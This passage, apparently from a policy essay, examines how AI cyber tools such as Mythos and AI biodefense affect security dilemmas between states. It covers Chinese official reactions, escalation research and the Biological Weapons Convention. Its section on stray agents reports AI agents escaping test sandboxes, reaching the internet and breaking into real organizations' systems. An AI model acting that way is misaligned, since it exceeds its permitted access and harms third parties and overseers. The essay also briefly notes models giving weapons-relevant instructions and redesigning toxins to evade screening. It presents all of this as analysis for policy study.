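Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, objected to this inequality in June. His argument centered on "one-way transparency," meaning that the United States could use Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese systems, but China could not do the same to American ones (Quartz, 2026). According to The Decoder, he called the model's abilities the equivalent of nuclear weapons for cyberspace and said China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability."

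Zhou was also promoting a product. By April his company, 360, claimed its own AI agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). The Decoder notes that nobody can check such claims without independent tests. If the claim is true, 360 has its own list of flaws it could use to break into American office computers, and an American planner could direct Zhou's complaint at China.

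Zhou's nuclear comparison is weak. A country that can destroy cities in retaliation can deter an attack even if it has no defense. Finding 1,000 flaws in a rival's software doesn't make a country's own software safer, and if the country reveals the flaws, the rival can repair them. Still, Zhou's reasoning resembles the action-reaction phenomenon McNamara described. Zhou wanted China to match an American tool because of what the tool could do, regardless of how its owner intended to use it.

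It is harder to show that Glasswing caused China to build anything. 360 had announced its agent by a few weeks after Glasswing launched, so it must have begun the work before the launch. Chinese companies would also want such tools to protect their customers even if Anthropic did not exist.

A more official reaction came on September 13, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and linked them to serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Chen called the change in cyber capabilities a "disruptive upgrade" and wrote that some countries could now find vulnerabilities in large numbers, connect them into attack routes and complete complex hacking tasks automatically.

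Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also left out China's own use of AI in hacking, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. His first concern was the danger AI poses to the Communist Party's political control, and he used his article to criticize American export controls. The article was partly an argument for policies the ministry already favored.

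The article is still good evidence that senior Chinese officials see these models as a possible danger. Chen complained about what the models could do in an attack, not about American hospitals becoming harder to hack. This fits the view that the tools themselves cause more alarm than the protection they provide.

### Defense inside a rival's networks

Some defensive work takes place in other countries' networks. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to such work.

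1. A government wants to know how a rival's hackers operate and whom they will attack next. The best information is often on the hackers' own computers.
2. Breaking in takes time, so the government has to start long before it needs a warning.
3. The rival finds the intruder. It cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to collect information or to prepare an attack, because both begin with the same hidden access.
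4. Even if the intruder only wants information now, it could use the same access to cause damage later. The rival therefore has reason to assume the worst.
5. The rival responds with intrusions of its own. When the first government finds those, it concludes that it was right to worry.

The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) did something like this to Chinese military hackers it called Byzantine Candor, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The NSA traced their attacks back through relay machines, broke into the hackers' own computers, and learned about their tools and targets. It could use this information to protect American networks. But if the Chinese military had found the intrusion, it would have seen American spies inside its own computers.

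Both governments already draw the conclusion Buchanan describes. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption, not only spying. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian later described this as preparation for possible large-scale destructive attacks, according to Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. China has published much less evidence for its claim than American agencies did on Volt Typhoon, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA broke in or, if it did, whether it was spying or preparing an attack.

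The United States has an open policy of operating in foreign networks. In 2018 the Pentagon announced that it would "defend forward," or disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source before it reached American networks. During that year's congressional elections, the military's Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. The Pentagon kept the policy in its 2023 cyber strategy. In March 2026 the White House published a strategy that promised to use both offensive and defensive operations and to give private companies incentives to help disrupt adversaries' networks. This gives rivals some reason to wonder whether a company with a powerful AI model will use it only to repair software.

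Some such operations stay outside a rival's territory. Cyber Command also sends teams to look for intruders in the networks of friendly governments that invite them. When American authorities broke up Volt Typhoon's earlier relay network, they removed malicious software from hijacked routers inside the United States. These operations pass Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon, unlike cutting off a Russian company's internet access.

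AI could make the dilemma worse just by making intrusions easier. Suppose A breaks into 20 of B's networks a year to get warning of attacks, and B discovers one intrusion in ten, or two a year. If AI agents let A break into 500 networks a year and B still discovers one in ten, B finds 50. B then sees 25 times as many apparent preparations for attack, even though A's purpose has not changed.

AI could also reduce the need to spy inside foreign networks. If A's detection systems reliably caught intruders in its own networks, A would gain less from watching them on their own computers. But intelligence agencies rarely give up a useful source because they have found another, so better defense at home probably wouldn't end the spying.

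### AI agents that stray

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions, such as running programs and connecting to other computers, without a person approving each one. Developers test agents' hacking skills in closed environments meant to keep them away from real systems, but those environments have sometimes failed. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that Mythos escaped its test environment and connected to the internet. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed more serious cases, in which agents being tested had broken into real organizations' systems.

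None of these cases is known to have caused a crisis between governments. But suppose a test in country A goes wrong and an AI agent enters the control network of an electricity company in country B. B's investigators find an intruder that came from A, used a previously unknown flaw and began to study the equipment. A's government denies involvement. It may be telling the truth and know less than B does, because the company that ran the test might not have noticed the intrusion yet.

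B's best guess would depend on how common such accidents are. If B finds 50 intrusions from A in a normal year and only one is an accident, B would be wrong 49 times out of 50 if it accepted A's excuse every time. If accidents were as common as deliberate intrusions, the excuse would be as likely to be true as false, but B wouldn't be much safer, because A's spies could use it as cover.

B would also look at how the intruder behaved. A human spy who found himself in the wrong network might leave quietly, but an AI agent trying to complete a test may keep going, copy passwords and move to more machines. If many copies of the agent did this at once, it would look like a coordinated campaign.

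Stray AI agents are an unusual version of the loss of control that Chyba warned about, because they may belong to a private company and have no military purpose. During a crisis, a government can order its own hackers to stay out of a rival's nuclear command network, but it cannot be sure that every company testing an agent will keep it out too.

### Do cyber operations lead to war?

An intrusion could alarm a rival, but governments have been breaking into one another's networks for decades without going to war over it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied one possible reason in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), using a survey experiment in which Americans read about hypothetical attacks on the United States. Some people read about a cyberattack and others about a conventional or nuclear attack with comparable effects.

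People who read about a cyberattack were less willing to retaliate with military force than people who read about other attacks, even when they thought the damage was about as bad. Kreps and Schneider concluded that people see a threshold between cyberattacks and other attacks, much as they see one between conventional and nuclear weapons. This threshold, or firebreak, helps stop a conflict from spreading.

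A survey of the American public cannot show what a Chinese or Russian leader would do, and its respondents were not experiencing the effects of a real attack, such as a power outage. But Schneider found similar caution among more experienced people in a separate study of war games held at the U.S. Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. The players were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force. They also hesitated to launch cyberattacks early in a crisis, partly because they feared escalation.

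In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan developed a theory of when cyber operations should lead to escalation and compared it with case studies of American dealings with major rivals and of international crises. They found that cyber operations rarely led to escalation and could sometimes help calm a crisis.

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computer systems. The cyberattack killed no one, and Iran did not respond to it with force.

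The Lonergans trace this restraint partly to the nature of cyber operations. Gaining access to a network takes a long time, so a government may have no suitable operation ready when it wants to retaliate. A cyber operation's effects are usually limited and hard to predict. Secrecy lets both sides avoid public humiliation. An attack can also expose access that a government would prefer to keep for spying.

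Case studies can understate the risk of intrusions, because governments choose which operations to carry out. If they avoid the ones that look likely to start a war, the record will contain mostly safe ones. The record shows that governments have managed the risk fairly well, but not that every intrusion would be safe.

### Would that restraint survive faster operations?

AI weakens some of the Lonergans' reasons more than others. If agents could break into a new network in hours, a government would be more likely to have a way to retaliate when it wanted to. It would also lose less by exposing its access, since it could soon get more. Better tools might make the effects of cyberattacks larger and more predictable, though damaging a power grid would still require detailed knowledge of its equipment.

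Secrecy would probably remain possible, at least for small operations. Leaders could still ignore an intrusion the public had not heard about, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Hundreds of intrusions at once would be harder to keep secret.

The threshold Kreps and Schneider found does not obviously depend on speed. People in their survey reacted to the means of attack, and an attack by an AI agent is still a cyberattack. People might react differently if they came to see the agents as weapons outside anyone's control, but the experiment did not test this.

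A faster attack also doesn't force leaders to respond faster. Interceptors in orbit have only minutes to act, but if an AI agent shuts down a port in ten minutes, the government can still take a week to decide how to respond. It may need that week to find out who was responsible.

The exception is a defense that strikes back automatically. Suppose A and B each have a system that answers an intrusion by disabling the machine it came from. If each reply takes ten minutes, the two systems could exchange 12 attacks in two hours, before either government had understood the first. Systems that only isolate their own side's machines could not have such an exchange, because neither would act on the other side's networks.

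Evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. According to Martin, the number of reported vulnerabilities had reached record levels by mid-September, but cyberattacks had not increased in proportion. But three months is a short period, and a count of attacks would miss hidden access that nobody has yet discovered or used.

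Stray agents fit this record least well. The Lonergans studied operations that governments had chosen, usually after people had considered how the other side might react. No government chooses where an agent goes when it strays outside a test, and it might enter a bank or an early-warning network for nuclear attack. Entering the warning network would be dangerous in a crisis even if the agent damaged nothing, because B could mistake it for an attempt to blind the network before a first strike.

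## Does AI biodefense weaken any deterrent a rival may rely on?

A vaccine cannot stop a nuclear warhead, so AI biodefense does not weaken a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could directly weaken only a biological deterrent, and international law bans biological weapons almost everywhere.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, each party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers even weapons kept only for retaliation. The convention allows vaccines, drugs and protective research, so a laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs.

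The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses to protect the ability of two openly declared arsenals to retaliate. But a government that complained that a rival's vaccine weakened its own biological deterrent would be admitting that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

The treaty had 189 parties in December 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). They include every nuclear-armed state except Israel. But it has no formal system for checking compliance, as the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining.

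### Which states might have a biological deterrent?

The United States accuses two nuclear-armed countries of having biological weapons programmes today. The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

The findings on Iran and China are weaker. American officials think Iran could use its legitimate research to produce lethal agents if its leaders ordered it, but they don't know whether the leaders have told scientists to keep that option open. They think China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s and say they cannot tell whether China ever eliminated it.

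In a statement on the treaty published by Embassy Life, Russia claims that it "consistently implements all its provisions." China's foreign ministry rejected similar findings in the 2023 American report as unfounded (Global Times, 2023). Iran has told other parties to the treaty that it had no biodefense programme, only some defensive studies. North Korea has made only one declaration under the treaty, in 1990, when it said it had nothing relevant to report.

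Suspicions of this kind have often been wrong. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), an essay collection commissioned by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a count of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. The United States began its programme during the Second World War partly because it wrongly feared that Germany had one.

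Even if the accusations are right, a secret weapon is a poor deterrent for the same reason that hidden access to a power grid is. Russia also has thousands of nuclear warheads, so it has little need for biological weapons to deter an attack. North Korea has more reason to rely on biological weapons as a deterrent, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller and its opponents already believe it has them. Better vaccines for American and South Korean troops could weaken that deterrent somewhat, but North Korea would still have its nuclear weapons.

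### Can good biodefense deter an attack?

Supporters of biodefense often describe it as deterrence by denial. A government that expects its rival to detect an outbreak quickly and protect most people has less reason to start one. In 2019, Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, co-hosted a workshop on making biological weapons obsolete.

Such a defense could also reduce nuclear danger. The United States has kept open the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a severe biological attack. Defense News' *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons* (2021) argues for relying on denial instead, and for limiting American nuclear weapons to deterring and answering nuclear attacks. Joe Biden supported that limit in 2020, but his administration did not adopt it. If the United States did, Russia and China would have one less reason to fear an American nuclear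 strike.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Defense University presented a new Biodeterrence Framework to more than 100 senior officials (Tune, 2026, *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*). A follow-up article, *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026), calls denial important but insufficient by itself. It points out that a state can hide weapons work inside legitimate science, that a weapon's effects may be delayed, and that investigators may struggle to identify the attacker.

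The difficulty of identifying an attacker is partly an argument for denial, since a vaccine works even when no one knows whom to punish. But an attacker who expects to escape punishment may also think a small chance of success is worth taking.

Supporters and critics of denial draw opposite lessons from COVID-19. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, argues that the parts of a system for stopping outbreaks were already visible during the pandemic, though governments used them imperfectly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, a contributor to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, thinks the pandemic showed how far the United States was from having such a system.

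In her view, a credible defense needs fast detection, a health system that can endure a long emergency, drug companies that can adapt quickly, good coordination between governments, and public cooperation. Officials responding to bird flu in cattle had said manufacturers could produce 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days. But each person needs two doses, so this supply would protect only about 62 million people, less than a fifth of the American population.

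The two readings of COVID-19 are compatible. Scientists developed vaccines at record speed, but more than a million Americans died. AI may help detect a disease or design a vaccine, but it will do much less to supply nurses or persuade people to get vaccinated. Government capacity may also be shrinking. Another War on the Rocks article reports that the Trump administration moved to cut or close several offices that dealt with unconventional weapons. NDU downsized its center on weapons of mass destruction.

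Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warns that claiming to be ready while defenses are weak could encourage states and terrorist groups to develop biological weapons. She would rather convince these groups and states that the weapons are not worth developing. Iraq worked on biological weapons from 1974 to 1996 and made large quantities of liquid anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it never learned to dry them for effective release. It loaded the liquid into bombs that would have destroyed most of it on impact. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed at every stage.

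She argued in 2024 that AI would not remove the need for hands-on expertise. In tests a year later, Anthropic's Opus 4 produced detailed instructions, which suggests that AI can supply more of the missing knowledge than she expected, though following instructions in a laboratory still takes skill. If the weapons remain as unreliable as she says, a government would be unwise to depend on them for deterrence, and a rival's vaccines would do little to weaken its deterrent.

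### Could a vaccine make a contagious weapon usable?

Vaccines could still endanger a rival by making a biological attack safer for the vaccinated country to launch. A highly contagious germ is normally a bad weapon because it can spread back to the country that released it. The philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, who also contributed to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, argue that no government that cares about its citizens, or even just its leaders, could risk using the worst engineered germs. Since other governments know this, a threat to use them would not be credible.

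A vaccine that only the attacker had would weaken this restraint. Suppose countries A and B each have 300 million people, B has no vaccine, and A releases a germ that would kill one in ten unprotected people.

| Share of A's population vaccinated | Share of deaths the vaccine prevents among vaccinated people | Deaths in A | Deaths in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 30 million | 30 million |
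| 70 percent | 97 percent | 9.6 million | 30 million |
| Everyone | 97 percent | 900,000 | 30 million |
| Everyone | 99.9 percent | 30,000 | 30 million |

The table leaves out any effect of vaccination on how far the germ spreads. It shows that a very good vaccine isn't enough if many people never receive it. Even if everyone in A received a vaccine that prevents 97 percent of deaths, 900,000 people would still die, which almost any government would consider a disaster. If the vaccine prevented 99.9 percent of deaths, a ruthless government might accept the deaths that remained.

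Curran and Eyal give a harsher example, in which a vaccine protects 97 percent of people and the other 3 percent, nine million people in A, die. They think such a loss would usually deter an attack, but admit that a state facing genocide might accept it. They also admit that "[b]eyond a certain level of efficacy, vaccines have dual-use potential," because better vaccines could make these weapons more tempting.

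Unlike missile interceptors, which would protect A from B's weapons, A's vaccine would protect it from a germ that A itself released. B would still have all its nuclear weapons after the release and could retaliate if it knew who was responsible. To risk releasing the germ, A would therefore have to expect that B could not identify it or would not dare to respond.

To attack this way, A would first need a vaccine for the germ it planned to release. Choosing the germ gives A an advantage over a defender, who has to guess which germ to prepare for. But the germ could change as it spread through billions of unvaccinated people and then return in a form the vaccine didn't stop. The Omicron variant of the coronavirus infected many vaccinated people in late 2021, about a year after mass vaccination began, although the vaccines still prevented many deaths.

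A would also have to keep the vaccine secret, or at least keep B from making enough of it. It would be hard to do either while testing the vaccine enough to trust it. Researchers normally measure how well a vaccine works by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people who may encounter the disease. If the germ had never circulated, A would have to rely on animal studies and blood tests or expose people deliberately. Millions of lives would then depend on an uncertain estimate of how well the vaccine works.

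Finally, A would have to vaccinate nearly everyone before the attack and give them time to develop immunity. Hiding a campaign of that size would be almost impossible, and the KGB's list of war indicators included much smaller campaigns. A could vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers, but would then have to accept tens of millions of civilian deaths. And if B's population fell ill while A's stayed healthy, B would have a strong reason to suspect A.

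These obstacles make an attack by an immunized country unlikely, but AI could reduce some of them by helping A design a better vaccine with a smaller team. AI could also help B produce its own vaccine sooner. If B needs 300 days, only A's people are protected for up to 300 days. If B needs 100 days, that period shrinks to at most 100. Fast vaccine development is therefore more worrying if only one country has it.

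The argument doesn't apply to every vaccine. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker can use it far from home without first vaccinating its own population. Vaccinating civilians against anthrax therefore does little to free a country to attack others, and it makes an attack on that country less effective.

### Do defenses against any germ cause less worry?

Filters, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs indoors even when no one knows which germ is present. Good masks can also protect people from an unfamiliar disease. These defenses don't depend on predicting what an attacker will use, so they are better suited to denying an attacker success than a vaccine for one agent is.

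Clean air and masks can slow or end an outbreak even when they are far from perfect. Suppose each sick person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3^10). If clean air and masks prevent half of all infections, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58 new cases (1.5^10). The outbreak still grows, but health agencies have much more time to develop a vaccine. If these defenses prevent more than two-thirds of infections, each person infects fewer than one other, and the outbreak dies out.

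Such defenses can also protect an attacker. Curran and Eyal list indoor-air sterilization and advanced protective equipment among the advantages that might make a rich country feel safer releasing a germ. If A could keep each sick person from infecting more than one other person, it would have less to fear from its own weapon, even without having prepared for that particular germ.

But A would find it hard to keep this protection to itself, because companies sell filters, lamps and masks around the world and B could buy them too. Equipping most of a country's buildings would take years, and people would still infect one another at home and in crowded places. A government that told everyone to wear masks before any outbreak would attract attention.

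Outbreak detection is the least useful of these defenses to an attacker. Its main benefit is warning, and a country that has released a germ already knows to expect an outbreak. Unlike missile interceptors, which help a country more if it strikes first, outbreak detection helps more if the country is the victim of a surprise attack.

| Defense | Does it work against an unknown germ? | Could it protect an attacker from its own germ? |
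|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for one germ | Usually not | Yes, if it works extremely well and nearly everyone receives it |
| Clean indoor air | Yes, if the germ spreads through indoor air | Partly, after years of installation |
| Masks | Yes, if the germ spreads through the air | Partly, for as long as people wear them properly |
| Broad outbreak detection | Yes, if it looks for any unusual illness or genetic material | Very little, because the attacker doesn't need the warning |

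Unreliable detection can still cause trouble. BioWatch, a network of air sensors that the United States set up after the September 2001 attacks, has had persistent false alarms, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Suppose a broader system tests one sample a day at each of 1,000 sites and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 tests. It would raise about 37 false alarms a year. Most would only waste time, but one during a crisis could make leaders think that a biological attack had begun.

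### What has AI measurably added?

AI has produced some results in countermeasure design, mostly in the laboratory. In January 2025, Susana Vázquez Torres, David Baker and colleagues reported that small proteins they had designed with AI protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. This is encouraging for biodefense because toxins can be used as weapons, but a treatment that works in mice may fail in people.

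Later that year, Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University described a team of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the coronavirus. Two of them bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. The experiment showed that AI agents can help produce promising candidates, but it did not show that they would prevent illness.

The evidence on detection is less direct. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities adapted a language model to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states. It predicted trends better than existing models over 19 months of data. This could help hospitals prepare, but forecasting a known disease is easier than detecting a new one.

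AI may also make it harder to monitor biological weapons work. The National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies warned in December 2025 that governments could use the same AI surveillance tools to support the Biological Weapons Convention or to evade it.

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI could redesign toxins so that DNA-screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested this on computers and did not make the toxins. Better screening could stop a terrorist group that has to order DNA, but it would have little effect on a government's weapons programme because a state can make its own.

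The best-known goal for faster vaccines has not yet been met. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to get a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19, it took 326 days to get from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to Britain's authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

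Design took very little of that time. Moderna, another vaccine maker, settled on its design within two days of the sequence's publication, partly because scientists had studied related viruses for years. AI could save more design time with an unfamiliar germ, but testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay. Those steps are also the hardest to hide, so a country trying to secretly vaccinate its population would gain less from faster design than the laboratory results might suggest.

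## When does AI biodefense look like a weapons programme?

Vaccine developers and weapon designers need to know many of the same things, including how a germ infects people, how it gets past the immune system and which drugs fail against it. Most biodefense still looks nothing like weapons work. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Christian Enemark counts detectors, air filters, disease monitoring and training for emergency crews as clearly benign, but he worries about threat characterization, the study of what weapon agents could do. AI can now do part of that research on a computer, which makes it even harder for outsiders to find out what the research is for.

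### Why does intent matter so much?

The first article of the treaty, which the United Nations page *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes, bans a country from developing or keeping germs and toxins unless it can justify their type and quantity for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." The same gram of anthrax can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what each plans to do with it. The article also bans, with no exception for protective work, weapons and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

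The purpose test keeps the treaty from going out of date. A list of banned germs would have missed the ones scientists later learned to engineer, and it would have stopped laboratories from growing germs to make vaccines. But under the purpose test, an inspector who finds a dangerous germ has to work out why the laboratory has it.

The article does not mention research, so governments have had to decide for themselves how much weapons research counts as defense. The United States loosened its interpretation over time. In 1975 the White House allowed "vulnerability studies" but said nothing about creating new germs. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make germs more virulent or more stable.

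By 2004 the government was setting up a biodefense center that planned to work in the areas Huxsoll had ruled out. Its deputy director summed up the tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." Enemark points out that the same words would describe a weapons programme. A year later, the State Department treated Chinese studies of how bacteria survive in the air as possible weapons research, and Enemark saw this as a double standard.

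### Tucker's biological security dilemma

In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, described a "biological security dilemma." Governments cannot reliably judge a rival's intentions, so they react to its capabilities. Suppose country A modifies a germ to check whether its vaccines still work. Country B sees A learning how to defeat vaccines, fears falling behind and begins similar research. A takes B's research as proof that the threat is real and expands its own. Both programmes may start out defensive, but Tucker thought this cycle could eventually lead to weapons work.

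A's results would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, so A has to keep them secret. That secrecy makes B more suspicious and may not prevent leaks. Tucker thought the greatest risk of a leak came from trusted insiders, who could carry a germ culture out of a laboratory in a small vial.

He doubted that the research was worth these risks. Terrorists' known efforts were crude, and scientists who invent a hypothetical weapon tend to imagine the one they would build themselves, which an enemy might not choose. This objection is weaker when the possible enemy is a state with skilled scientists, and it hardly applies when the researchers are copying something that already exists.

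The biological dilemma is less dangerous in a crisis than the one missile defense creates. A suspected germ weapon gives B no reason to fire its missiles early, because disease acts too slowly to disable them before B could launch. More of the harm would come in peacetime, as governments spent more on dangerous research and trusted the treaty less. But if a natural outbreak struck B during a later confrontation, leaders who already believed that A had germ weapons would be quicker to blame A.

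### Three secret American projects

A week before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested the limits of the treaty. Its article, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), reported that some American officials had worried about breaking the treaty.

**Clear Vision** was a CIA project to test a model of a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy one. It had the model built after its spies failed to obtain a real one, then ran two sets of tests to see how well the model spread a harmless substitute for germs.

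Bacchus was a small germ factory that Pentagon experts built in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy. They wanted to know whether a terrorist could do the same without being noticed. The plant made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax.

**Jefferson** included a plan to recreate a modified strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The United States asked for a sample to test its own vaccine, and Russia promised one but did not send it. The Pentagon's intelligence agency then prepared to make the strain itself. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had made the strain and that the department planned to make it once its reviews were complete. Enemark writes as if the agency had already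 made it.

Washington called all three projects defensive because of their purpose. Clarke said the treaty allowed purely defensive work with small quantities of an agent, and pointed to repeated legal reviews. Asked why the work had been secret, she said some countries were "trying to do very bad things" and that the United States should tell them as little as possible.

The legal case is strongest against Clear Vision, because the ban on delivery systems applies regardless of the developer's intentions. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. A State Department official argued at the time that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb. The CIA replied that its lawyers had approved the work, and intelligence officials stressed that the model lacked a fuse and other parts that would have made it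 a weapon.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, has made statements that support both sides. He told Miller and colleagues that the research, as they described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal." But Enemark cites him as saying that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defensive purposes, because a country could then build every component of a weapon and call it defense. That argument is hard to rebut. American law may have added to the confusion, since a 1990 statute does exempt delivery systems made for protective purposes.

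The other two projects are easier to defend. The bacteria in Nevada were harmless, but Enemark thinks the plant may have counted as banned equipment because it could have produced real anthrax. He considers Jefferson the closest to being lawful. It would have made a gram or less of a strain already described in a journal, to test a vaccine that American soldiers were receiving.

Russia disagreed about Jefferson, even though Russian scientists had created the anthrax strain involved. The Acronym Institute quotes Alexander Gorbovsky, an official in Russia's Munitions Agency, who said that countries could develop vaccines but that "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation of the ban."

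### What did leaving them out of the declarations cost?

Parties to the treaty exchange yearly declarations about their biodefense work. The United States had presented its own as the standard for others, but it had declared none of the three projects. According to Miller and colleagues, the Pentagon had not even told the White House about the Nevada plant.

Tucker thought the omissions made it harder for the United States to convince other countries that its biodefense was harmless. They led some people to suspect that it was hiding work it knew to be legally doubtful. If Iran had run the same projects in secret, Tucker wrote, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. The Bush administration seemed to suggest that the declarations covered only the Defense Department, not the CIA. That would have opened a large loophole, and it could not explain why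 the Nevada plant was left out, because the Defense Department built it.

The disclosures also came weeks after the administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. Officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting projects like these was a significant reason for the decision. Clarke denied this ("Absolutely not"), but her objections to the draft included the information it would reveal about American biodefense.

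Foreign governments said little in public. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger quotes a European official who feared that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefense. Leonard predicted that a marginal violation would not become a big issue unless some government had other reasons to raise it. The September 11 attacks then drew attention away from the projects. No government is publicly known to have started a weapons programme because of the three projects, so the known harm is a loss of trust in American declarations.

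### Did fear of the United States sustain the Soviet programme?

The best-known evidence for the biological security dilemma comes from the Soviet Union. When President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, Soviet officials did not believe him. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of it and thought the Americans were only hiding their work better (quoted in Enemark).

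The United States had encouraged that belief. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes an FBI and army operation, begun in 1965, to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling Moscow that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

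The timing suggests cause and effect, but the historians who know the case best have not settled the question. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their view is that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim from the book, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

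Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and he noted that the Communist Party documents he had obtained never mention the deception. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, though they depend on memory.

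The expansion also had other explanations. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) considers how the military bought weapons and how far Soviet biology had fallen behind, as well as how Soviet leaders saw their rivals. Scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country could get support by promising military uses. The programme began around 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one, so fear of the United States cannot explain why it started.

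Alibek may remember accurately, but his account doesn't settle the matter. Zilinskas points out that even managers in the civilian part of the programme, where Alibek worked, lacked the clearances to know how the leadership made such decisions. Alibek's account is still good evidence of what the scientists believed. That belief may have made it easier to keep them working on illegal weapons, since they could tell themselves that the Americans were doing the same.

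The case is also a poor guide to how rivals react to real biodefense. Alibek and his colleagues wrongly believed that Nixon's promise hid a secret weapons programme, and American agents were telling Moscow that one existed. If the deception had any effect, it shows that lying to a rival about germ weapons is dangerous. A government can avoid that mistake much more easily than it can avoid developing a vaccine that a rival misunderstands.

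### How often does fear of a rival produce germ weapons?

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, doubt that anyone can confidently attribute past biological weapons programmes to fear of rivals. They count only about two dozen countries with organized programmes since 1900, and in most cases nobody knows precisely why the programme began. Poland's programme, which dates from the 1930s, may have been a response to suspected Soviet weapons or a means of sabotaging an occupying army.

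The United States received reports of German germ weapons during the Second World War, but they were poor. Cross and Carus think officials accepted the reports because they justified a programme that influential scientific advisers already wanted.

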